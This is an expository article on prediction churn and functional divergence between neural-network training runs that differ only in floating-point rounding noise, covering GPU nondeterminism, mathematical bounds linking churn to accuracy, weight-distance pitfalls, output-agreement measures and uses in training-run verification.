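# Prediction churn and functional divergence between training runs that differ only in numerical noise

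## Where numerical noise comes from and how two runs are compared

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two models give different predictions. Some churn is expected between models that differ in data or design. It also appears between models trained with the same data, settings and random seed, when the two training runs differ only in how their arithmetic was rounded. Such models usually reach almost the same accuracy, but their predictions on individual inputs can differ much more than the size of a rounding error would suggest.

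In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, five times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with every random seed fixed. The runs had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 76.60% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, but the churn between two runs, meaning the share of test images they labelled differently, averaged 14.68%. When the researchers instead varied the seeds and suppressed the differences in rounding, churn was 14.89%.

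Those two experiments isolate two kinds of noise. Numerical noise is a difference in rounding between runs, caused by doing the arithmetic in a different order, at a different precision or on different hardware. Seed noise comes from the randomness deliberately built into training: the initial weights, the order of the data, augmentation (randomly altering the training examples) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). A same-seed rerun repeats a training run with the same data, seeds and hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size), so the two runs differ only in numerical noise.

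### Rounding and the order of addition

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. Training starts from random initial weights $w_0$ and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss), and computes the gradient $g_t$, which gives the direction in which to move each weight. In the simplest version the update is

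$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size called the learning rate. The weights after the last step are the final model. Most of the work in a step consists of long sums. The gradient adds up contributions from every example in the batch, and each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is itself a sum of products.

Computers do these sums in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates it with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, three digits cannot hold that, and the computer stores 1250. Every addition rounds like this before the next one begins, so it matters which numbers meet first. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit floating point with $a = 65504$, $b = -65504$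 and $c = 1$:

$$(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$a + (b + c) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

In the second line, $b + c$ should be −65503, but neighbouring 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the result rounds back to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

The order of addition can affect longer sums more. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, though it chose the values to make the effect extreme. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports a more ordinary case, in which shuffling a million random 64-bit numbers before adding them changed the total by two or three parts in $10^{15}$. Training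 commonly uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, which are rounded much more coarsely.

### What changes the order

Most training happens on GPUs, processors with thousands of small cores that work in parallel. Suppose a hundred cores each hold one number, and a program must add them into a single total. The simplest program has each core add its number as soon as it is ready, using an instruction called an atomic addition. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but the order depends on which cores finish first. Parallel sums on CPUs have the same problem. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one such sum ten times on a CPU with unchanged inputs and got five different answers, all of which agreed to fifteen significant digits. A version that enforced the order gave the same answer all ten times.

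Thinking Machines Lab argues that atomic additions cause much less of the irreproducibility in machine learning than people often assume. Library programmers have largely replaced them with sums in a fixed order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time. A language model's forward pass, which computes its output, typically contains no atomic additions.

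Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, but attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, is an exception there. *DASH* (2026) explains the mechanism in FlashAttention, a widely used implementation. The program divides the text among processors, each processor has only part of certain gradients, and the conventional code combines the parts by atomic addition. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the popular training framework PyTorch, lists three of PyTorch's four attention implementations as nondeterministic in the backward pass by default.

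A second source of noise is the choice of algorithm. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has several algorithms for convolution, the basic operation of many image classifiers, and an optional PyTorch setting times them and uses the fastest. Because timings fluctuate, the same machine may use a different algorithm in the next run, one that adds numbers in a different order.

The type of GPU matters as well. GPU models differ in their compute units and caches, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out, so software cuts the same matrix multiplication into different pieces on each. The circuits differ too. Badash and colleagues asked two NVIDIA chips for

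$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001.$$

For a calculation whose exact answer is 0.002, an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. Neither chip is faulty. The IEEE 754 standard for floating point fixes the result of each individual addition, but these chips use specialised circuits to add several products at once, and the standard does not specify the order or intermediate rounding inside those circuits. NVIDIA warns in the documentation for its matrix routines that the same function with the same inputs may give different bits on another GPU architecture or with a different number of threads.

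Finally, numerical noise can come from how the batch is split. A program can share a large batch among several GPUs, which is called data parallelism, or pass it through each GPU in smaller micro-batches, and then combine the gradients of the pieces. Mathematically, the result equals the gradient of the undivided batch. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this on a small model with a batch split into four pieces, and every gradient matches to within $1.49 \times 10^{-8}$, with the difference due to rounding. According to *CertiSum* (2026), the order of addition changes with the number of pieces and can also change with the route the GPUs use to combine their partial sums, which communication software chooses based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. Rerunning a job on eight GPUs instead of sixteen therefore changes the arithmetic, even if the chips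 are identical.

Seed noise can also introduce numerical noise. Zhuang and colleagues trained small networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset using a TPU, a Google accelerator that repeats its calculations exactly when the inputs arrive in the same order. They put all 50,000 training images in a single batch and varied only the order of the images inside it. Mathematically, the order cannot matter because every step sums over the same images, but the models' predictions still diverged.

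### What a seed fixes, and what repeats on which machine

A random seed is the starting value of a pseudo-random number generator. Fixing it fixes every number the program draws from that generator, and therefore the initial weights, the shuffling and the dropout. It does not control when each core finishes, which model of GPU is used or the size of a micro-batch. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, note that a researcher can seed the initial weights but can only switch cuDNN's nondeterminism on or off. In one test of a single operation, this nondeterminism changed the output by 0.003%. Switching it off slows training by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the chip. According to its documentation, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with the same seed. Large models are affected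 too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained a language model of one billion weights again from the same seed and got a model that behaved differently.

Switching the nondeterminism off deals with only part of the problem, because some differences have nothing random about them. NVIDIA's guide to floating-point determinism makes the distinction concrete, since the library it describes lets a programmer choose how repeatable a sum should be:

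| Guarantee | Same GPU, repeated | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | result may vary | result may vary |
| Run-to-run | identical bits | result may differ, though each GPU repeats its own |
| GPU-to-GPU | identical bits | identical bits |

The middle row causes the most confusion. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language-model training run built so that outsiders can audit any step, uses "determinism" only for repetition on one machine and "bitwise reproducibility" for agreement across hardware. Training can have the first without the second, so a laboratory whose repeated runs match bit for bit can't assume that other hardware would produce the same model. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the seed and the software version and turned on the deterministic settings. Repeated training on one type of GPU then gave identical results, but training on three types (an A40, a Titan XP and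 an RTX 2080 Ti) gave three different models.

These small differences matter mainly because they grow during training. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a discrepancy in one gradient shifts the weights, and the shifted weights alter every later gradient. Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap between the weights of models trained on different GPU types widened as training went on. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other noise and found that a small change to a single weight early in training reliably led two otherwise identical runs to different final models.

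### Measuring the gap between two runs

The definition of churn comes from an engineering problem at Google. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, wanted to replace one version of a classifier with a better one without needlessly changing answers along the way. For two classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, churn is

$$C(f_1, f_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f_1(x_i) \neq f_2(x_i)\right],$$

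where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Strictly, their definition averages over every input that the classifiers might meet, and a test set supplies an estimate. The correct answers appear nowhere in the formula, so anyone can measure churn on unlabelled data.

An aggregate metric is one number averaged over many inputs. The usual one for a classifier is accuracy, which does need the correct labels $y_i$:

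$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

Average loss is another, and so is solve rate, the share of problems that a model solves.

Weight distance ignores the outputs altogether and compares the two lists of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Zhuang and colleagues first scale each list to unit length and then take the ordinary Euclidean (L2) distance:

$$d(w_1, w_2) = \left\lVert \frac{w_1}{\lVert w_1\rVert} - \frac{w_2}{\lVert w_2\rVert} \right\rVert .$$

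Here $\lVert w \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Kwok and colleagues use the same distance without the scaling, so distances reported in different papers are not always comparable.

Two toy classifiers show how the three measures differ. Each takes two numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, computes a weighted sum as its score, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. Model A has weights (3, 4) and model B has weights (4, 3).

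| Input | Correct answer | Model A (score) | Model B (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | yes (7) | yes (7) |
| (2, 1) | yes | yes (10) | yes (11) |
| (1, 2) | yes | yes (11) | yes (10) |
| (2, 2) | no | yes (14) | yes (14) |
| (−1, −1) | no | no (−7) | no (−7) |
| (−2, −1) | no | no (−10) | no (−11) |
| (−1, −2) | no | no (−11) | no (−10) |
| (−2, −2) | no | no (−14) | no (−14) |
| (−1, 1) | yes | yes (1) | no (−1) |
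| (1, −1) | yes | no (−1) | yes (1) |

Both models get eight of the ten answers right, so their accuracy is 80%. They disagree on the last two inputs, so churn is 20%. Both weight vectors have length 5. Dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$.

A and B disagree on two inputs but have equal accuracy because each is right on one of them. The two disagreements cancel when accuracies are compared, but churn counts both. In a more realistic example from Cormier and colleagues, one classifier is 90% accurate and the other 91%, and churn between them can be as low as 1% or as high as 19%.

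Churn also misses differences that change no answer, such as the scores of 10 and 11 on the input (2, 1). Functional divergence is the broader term for any difference in what two models output, including differences like this one. Researchers measure it through output agreement, which is how closely the outputs match input by input. Measures of output agreement include churn, the correlation between scores, and distances between probability distributions. Weight distance is harder to interpret. Doubling both of A's weights would leave every answer in the table unchanged, yet the unscaled distance between the old and new weights would be 5. Scaling the weights to unit length removes this particular problem.

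Churn and accuracy also depend on the test inputs. Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source, such as night-time pictures for a classifier trained on daylight street scenes. Training does not correct the model's answers on such inputs, so churn on them can be high even when it is low on an ordinary test set.

### Repeating a run to check it

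Verifiers, who check claims about how a developer trained a model, face this problem. Srivastava and colleagues describe a client who pays a company to train a model and then suspects the company of tampering with the data or stopping early. An auditor repeats the training with the company's data, settings and seeds. Both sides keep a hash, a short fingerprint, of the weights at regular checkpoints, and a binary search through the hashes finds the first checkpoint at which the two runs differ. Proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI include a variant that needs less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that an outside party rerun only small segments of a declared training run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that the verifier choose the segments at random.

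Comparing hashes works only if honest training produces the same weights twice. A single different bit changes the hash, so an honest company fails the check if its auditor uses another type of GPU. The auditor could accept small discrepancies, but Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might then hide a harmful change among them. Some methods make a rerun bit-exact, meaning identical in every stored bit, across some types of GPU. An auditor who doesn't use them needs to know how much two honest runs can differ.

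## What mathematics says about accuracy, disagreement and weight distance

If we know only the accuracy of two models, we can use simple arithmetic to put limits on how much they disagree, although the limits are wide.

### The limits that accuracy puts on churn

Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two models' error rates, meaning one minus their accuracies. On every test input, either both models are right, only the first is right (a share $b$ of the inputs), only the second is right (a share $c$), or both are wrong (a share $d$). So

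$$e_1 = c + d, \qquad e_2 = b + d.$$

When exactly one model is right, the two must disagree. When both are wrong, they may give the same wrong answer or different ones. Churn $C$ therefore lies between $b + c$ and $b + c + d$. Since $b + c$ is at least $|b - c| = |e_1 - e_2|$, and $b + c + d$ is at most $b + c + 2d = e_1 + e_2$,

$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; C \;\le\; e_1 + e_2.$$

Two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same input. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues prove the upper limit in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) and warn that test accuracy alone is not enough to infer churn.

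If two 90% accurate models made mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of inputs, so churn would be 18% or slightly more. Real reruns disagree much less than independent mistakes would imply. Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models that differed only in numerical noise. The models had error rates of about 23.4%, which allows churn of up to 46.8%, but measured churn was 14.68%. Churn includes every image that only one model gets right, so those images make up at most 14.68% of the test set, and each model is wrong where the other is right on at most about half of that, or 7.3%. Both models must therefore be wrong on at least 16% of the images, which is more than two thirds of each model's mistakes.

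Because the limits depend on accuracy, the same churn can mean different things for different models. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists several ways to adjust for this. One divides churn by a model's error rate. Another rescales churn from 0 to 1 between the smallest and largest values the two error rates allow. For Zhuang and colleagues' models, the second method gives 14.68 / 46.8, or about 0.31.

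A third, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for agreement by chance, which matters when one answer is rare. Suppose two models each flag 5% of inputs as suspicious and their churn is just 6%. Each model then shares only two fifths of its flagged inputs with the other. Models that flagged 5% at random would have churn of 9.5%, so kappa is $1 - 0.06/0.095 \approx 0.37$, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

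### Why accuracy hardly moves between runs

The limits allow large churn at equal accuracy, but they don't explain why accuracy stays so stable in practice. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) offers an explanation based on 60,000 training runs of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. With 64 passes through the training data, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

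For each test image $i$, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get it wrong. Suppose that runs make errors independently on different images, so that knowing a run got one image wrong gives no information about whether it got another one wrong. Each image is then like a biased coin that every run tosses afresh. A coin with bias $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, the variances of independent coins add up, and averaging over $n$ images divides the total by $n^2$:

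$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

According to Jordan (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149.

Pairs of individual images also fit the independence assumption. In one pair, 36.2% of runs got the first image right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million image pairs in the test set, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points, and the images in those pairs looked similar.

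Only images that some runs get right and others get wrong contribute to the variance in accuracy between runs. The usual textbook formula instead assumes that every image has the same chance of error, and it would predict a spread of about 0.23 points here.

The assumption fails when training is short. After four passes through the data, the formula predicts 0.22 points but the observed figure was 0.56, so some of those runs were better than others in general. The formula holds if the runs' errors are independent, whatever makes the runs differ, but Jordan tested that independence on runs with different seeds rather than runs that differ only in numerical noise.

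### Accuracy on the whole distribution

A run that scores above average on a test set may be a better model, or it may have been lucky with the contested images. To separate the two, Jordan looks at true error, the error rate a run would have on an infinitely large test set drawn from the same distribution. Distribution-wise variance is the variance of true error between runs.

Test-set variance overestimates it. Write $\mathrm{err}_S$ for the error rate on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples, $\mathrm{err}$ for the true error, and $\mathrm{err}_{x}$ for the error on a single example, which is 0 or 1. Averaged over possible test sets,

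$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)\right] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}) + \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_{x})\right].$$

The first term is almost exactly the real difference in quality between runs. The second comes from chance on contested examples and shrinks as the test set grows. The second term at least offsets the slight reduction from the factor $1 - 1/n$ in the first, because the variance on single examples is at least as large as the variance of their average.

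To estimate the real difference between runs, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance, then multiplies by $n/(n-1)$. The rounded figures above give $0.149^2 - 0.145^2 \approx 0.0012$, or a standard deviation of about 0.034 points, close to Jordan's own estimate of 0.033. The true variance between runs is therefore about a twentieth of the variance observed on the test set. Across 1,000 runs of a larger ResNet on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 on the distribution.

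A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that scored best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by 0.02 points, so retraining until a run scores well mostly fits the test set.

Unstable training can be an exception, with runs that differ in accuracy on the whole distribution the test set was drawn from. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.80 points on the test set but 0.21 on the distribution. For the larger model it was 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation on the test set reflected differences that hold across the distribution. The variance in accuracy on the distribution also rises when the data is unlike the training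 data.

The runs may still have learned different functions. Two runs with identical true error can reach the upper limit on churn, because true error is an average over inputs.

### A calculation linking churn to accuracy

Jordan's formula also directly links churn to the stability of accuracy. The calculation below uses that formula, but Jordan does not state the result.

For image $i$, let $D_i$ be the probability that two independent runs give it different labels. One way for this to happen is that exactly one run is right, which has probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. So $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is at most $D_i/2$. Average churn $C$ is the mean of the $D_i$, and therefore

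$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D_i}{2} = \frac{C}{2n}.$$

With two classes the two sides are equal, because one of two disagreeing models must be right.

Summers and Dinneen observed churn of 10.6% after a one-bit change to the starting weights. At a similar churn of 10.7% on a test set of 10,000 images, more than a thousand images change their predicted label between runs. The variance of accuracy is still at most $0.107/20{,}000$, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.23 percentage points.

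The two runs disagree on 1,070 images. If exactly one run is right on each of these images, and either is equally likely to be right, the difference between their numbers of correct answers behaves like the difference between heads and tails in 1,070 tosses of a fair coin, which is typically about $\sqrt{1070} \approx 33$. The two accuracies would therefore typically differ by about 33 images out of 10,000, or 0.33 points. This matches the difference expected between two runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

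The same bound explains the ImageNet result that the subject began with. Churn of 14.68% on 50,000 test images allows a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.12 points, and Zhuang and colleagues measured 0.05 over five runs. A larger test set would make accuracy vary less between runs but would not reduce churn. The bound depends on errors being independent. When training is unstable, as with the larger BERT model, real differences in quality between runs add to the variation in accuracy.

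### When disagreement equals error

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that churn is often close to the error rate, which is halfway between zero and churn's upper limit. They trained pairs of classifiers on separate halves of the data, and the two agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the correct labels. This held for neural networks and for simpler methods such as decision trees.

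Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that when two networks are trained on the same data with different seeds, their disagreement rate nearly equals their test error. They also proved that expected disagreement between two runs equals their expected error if the pooled votes of many runs are calibrated, meaning that the share of runs voting for a class matches how often that class is correct. For example, among all the inputs where 70% of runs vote "cat", 70% are cats.

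A two-class case shows why. Consider the inputs where 70% of runs vote "cat" and 30% vote "dog".

- Two random runs disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- By calibration, 70% of these inputs are cats, on which 30% of runs are wrong, and 30% are dogs, on which 70% of runs are wrong. The error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The same holds at every other share of votes, so it holds overall. With more classes, if $q_k$ is the share of votes for class $k$, both quantities equal the average of $\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$. Calibration makes the correct label behave like the vote of one more run, so comparing a run with the truth is statistically the same as comparing it with another run.

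The theorem applies whatever makes the runs differ, including numerical noise, but it assumes that the pool of networks is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the initial weights differed, error averaged 33.7% and disagreement 30.7%. They proved that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of how far the pool is from calibrated, but for these networks that limit was 9.8 points, about three times the actual gap.

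Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained classifiers on five image datasets, ten runs each, with different seeds. They were not testing the equality, but their results allow a wider check of it, because subtracting their accuracies from 100% gives the error rates to compare with churn.

| Dataset | Error | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% |
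| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| iNaturalist (plant and animal species) | 39.0% | 27.0% |

The equality holds well on the first three datasets. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, the runs agree with one another far more often than with the labels, so the theorem implies that their pooled votes are not calibrated. Zhuang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, which differed only in numerical noise, show the same pattern. An auditor who expected churn to match error would therefore overestimate how much honest reruns disagree on ImageNet.

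Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise the more basic objection that the result can't be relied on to estimate error without labels, because checking calibration requires labels, and with labels one could measure the error directly. Calibration on one dataset also may not carry over to another. In an ensemble of 25 networks, they found that calibration was worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on pictures from another source. Jiang and colleagues accept that the argument is circular when nobody knows beforehand whether calibration holds.

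Disagreement can still be informative when calibration fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, reports two image sets where calibration failed but ranking models by how much they agreed nearly reproduced their ranking by accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.979 and 0.926, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't give an estimate of any one model's error.

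Nakkiran and Bansal found that the equality also fails for individual inputs. If every run's model labels a picture of a wolf as a dog, disagreement on that picture is zero and error is 100%. On other inputs, disagreement is higher than error, and the differences roughly cancel when averaged over all inputs.

Jordan proved that with two classes and a calibrated pool, the luck term in test-set variance is exactly the error rate divided by $2n$. This matches the $C/(2n)$ above, because churn and error are equal in this case. Across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula accounted for 99.6% of the differences in how much accuracy varied. So with calibrated training, some variation in test accuracy is unavoidable unless the error rate is zero.

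### Weight distance can mislead in both directions

Churn and accuracy say nothing about the weights, and the weights turn out to be a poor guide to churn. Consider a small network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by a weight and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. The output is a weighted sum of the two:

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0,\,u_1x) + v_2\max(0,\,u_2x).$$

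Suppose the weights $(u_1, u_2, v_1, v_2)$ are $(1, -1, 2, -3)$. Swapping the two hidden units gives $(-1, 1, -3, 2)$. The sum contains the same two terms in the opposite order, so the two networks give the same output for every $x$ and their churn is zero. But the distance between the two lists of weights is $\sqrt{58} \approx 7.6$. Even after both lists are scaled to unit length, the distance is 1.97, and the largest possible is 2.

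Rescaling a unit has a similar effect. Multiplying $u_1$ by 10 and dividing $v_1$ by 10 gives $(10, -1, 0.2, -3)$. The hidden unit now passes on a number ten times larger, but the output weight is ten times smaller, so the output doesn't change. The distance from the original weights is 9.2, or 1.00 after scaling both weight vectors to unit length.

Real networks have enormous numbers of such equivalents. Ten hidden units in a single layer can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and each unit of this type can also be rescaled by a continuous range of factors. Same-seed reruns start with their units in the same order, so large-scale reordering is probably less of a concern for them than for runs with different initial weights.

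Models with nearly identical weights can also give different answers. Model A from the earlier toy example has weights (3, 4) and answers "yes" if its score is positive. On the input (1, −0.74), its score is 3 − 2.96 = 0.04, so it answers "yes". Changing the second weight from 4 to 4.1 lowers the score to −0.034, and the answer becomes "no". After scaling to unit length, the distance between the old and new weights is about 0.01, compared with 0.28 between models A and B.

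For a model as simple as this one, it is possible to work out when a weight change is too small to matter. If the weights $w$ change by $\delta$, the score on input $x$ changes by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$. The answer cannot change as long as

$$|w\cdot x| > \lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

On the input (2, 1), where A's score is 10, the weights could move by any distance below 4.47 without changing the answer. On (1, −0.74), a move of just over 0.03 could change it. The distance needed to change the answer therefore varies from input to input, and it depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary, the line where the score is zero. In a deep network, the effect of a weight also depends on all the layers after it, so it is much harder to find a useful limit on how far the weights can move without changing the answer.

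### The margin condition

Bhojanapalli and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the condition in terms of outputs. Most classifiers assign a probability to every class and choose the class with the largest. The margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the largest probability and the second largest, and it measures the model's confidence in its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

Suppose the first model chooses class $a$ and the second chooses class $b$. In the first model, $a$ is ahead of $b$ by at least $\gamma_1$. In the second, $b$ is ahead of $a$ by at least $\gamma_2$. To get from one to the other, the probabilities of these two classes must move by at least $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ in total. So if $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities the two models give to class $k$, their labels can differ only if

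$$\sum_k |p_k - p'_k| \;\ge\; \gamma_1 + \gamma_2.$$

Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, in which churn is at most the share of inputs where this sum exceeds the smaller of the two margins. Either version suggests reducing churn by bringing the models' probabilities closer together or by making each model more confident.

Given this condition, churn might come mostly from near-ties, where a tiny change in probability changes the answer. To test this, Bhojanapalli and colleagues defined surrogate churn, which divides each model's probabilities by the largest of them and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, ordinary churn is 1 but surrogate churn is only about 0.04. If near-ties explained all the churn, surrogate churn would be tiny,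 but on ImageNet it averaged 35.0%, compared with 15.2% for ordinary churn.

The models' probabilities differ by a lot, but the 35.0% also includes inputs whose label stayed the same, so it does not show how confident the models were on the inputs where they disagreed.

A second model gave a different answer on 44.8% of the images that one model got wrong, and also on 5.9% of the images that the first model classified correctly.

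### Finer measures of output agreement

Since churn ignores everything except the final label, researchers also compare the probabilities themselves. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p') = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{p'_k},$$

averaged over inputs. It is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. It can be infinite if one model rules out a class that the other considers possible, and swapping the models changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence fixes both problems by comparing each model with the average of the two.

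KL divergence and churn can rank the same differences in opposite orders, as two invented cases show:

| First model | Second model | Same label? | Sum of differences | $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | no | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.40) | yes | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.33 |

The pair with the same label has a KL divergence about 400 times larger. Anyone who acts only on the label would care about the first row, while someone who relies on the model's confidence would care more about the second.

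The two measures are still related, because Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of differences to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, with KL in natural logarithms. By the margin condition, if the KL divergence on an input is 0.02, the label cannot change when the two margins add up to more than 0.2. A low KL divergence therefore rules out disagreement only on confident answers.

Correlation is another option when each output is a single number, such as a score or the share of times a language model answers a prompt in a certain way. It measures whether the two models rank and space the inputs alike, but ignores differences in overall level. If one model's scores are all exactly 0.2 higher than the other's, the correlation is still 1, although applying the same cut-off to both models could lead to different decisions on many inputs.

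Other measures look inside the network. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations, the numbers that a layer's units produce for each input. For each model, take the activations on the same set of inputs and subtract each unit's average. Then build a table $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large when the model represents the two inputs similarly. With $L$ as the corresponding table for the other model, the linear version of CKA is

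$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Swapping hidden units only reorders the terms in each dot product, so $K$ stays the same and swapping doesn't affect CKA as it does weight distance. Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change CKA either. But rescaling a single unit does change $K$, even when the next layer undoes it, so CKA can show a difference between networks whose outputs are the same.

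High CKA doesn't guarantee agreement either. Models A and B in the earlier toy example both compute their predictions directly from the two input numbers. If we treat those numbers as the last hidden layer, the models have identical representations and their CKA is exactly 1, but the churn between them is 20%.

All the output measures above compare two models at a time. With several reruns, it can also be useful to know the share of inputs on which at least two models in the group disagree, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* calls "ambiguity". If ten runs each depart from the common answer on a different 1% of inputs, any two of them have churn of 2%, but the group's ambiguity is 10%.

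### When the measurement itself is noisy

These measures assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. But a language model usually picks its words at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers to the same question. This sampling makes two models look less alike than they are. For example, if a model answers a prompt "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, two exact copies of it, asked once each, will disagree 42% of the time.

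Turning off the random choice of words does not fully solve the problem, because running a finished model (inference) also introduces numerical noise. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models always chose the most probable next word, yet only 12% to 58% of responses were identical when the same model ran again, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the final verdicts on those responses changed.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares pairs of language models on the same questions. Noise from the models' varying answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of test questions.

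One remedy is to measure how often each model disagrees with itself. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a prompt with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. Single answers from the two disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers from the first model disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two from the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreements leaves

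$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2.$$

The result is zero when the models behave identically on the prompt and positive otherwise. For example, if $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$, the models disagree 50% of the time. Of those 50 percentage points, 46 come from the models' own inconsistency and 4 from the difference between them.

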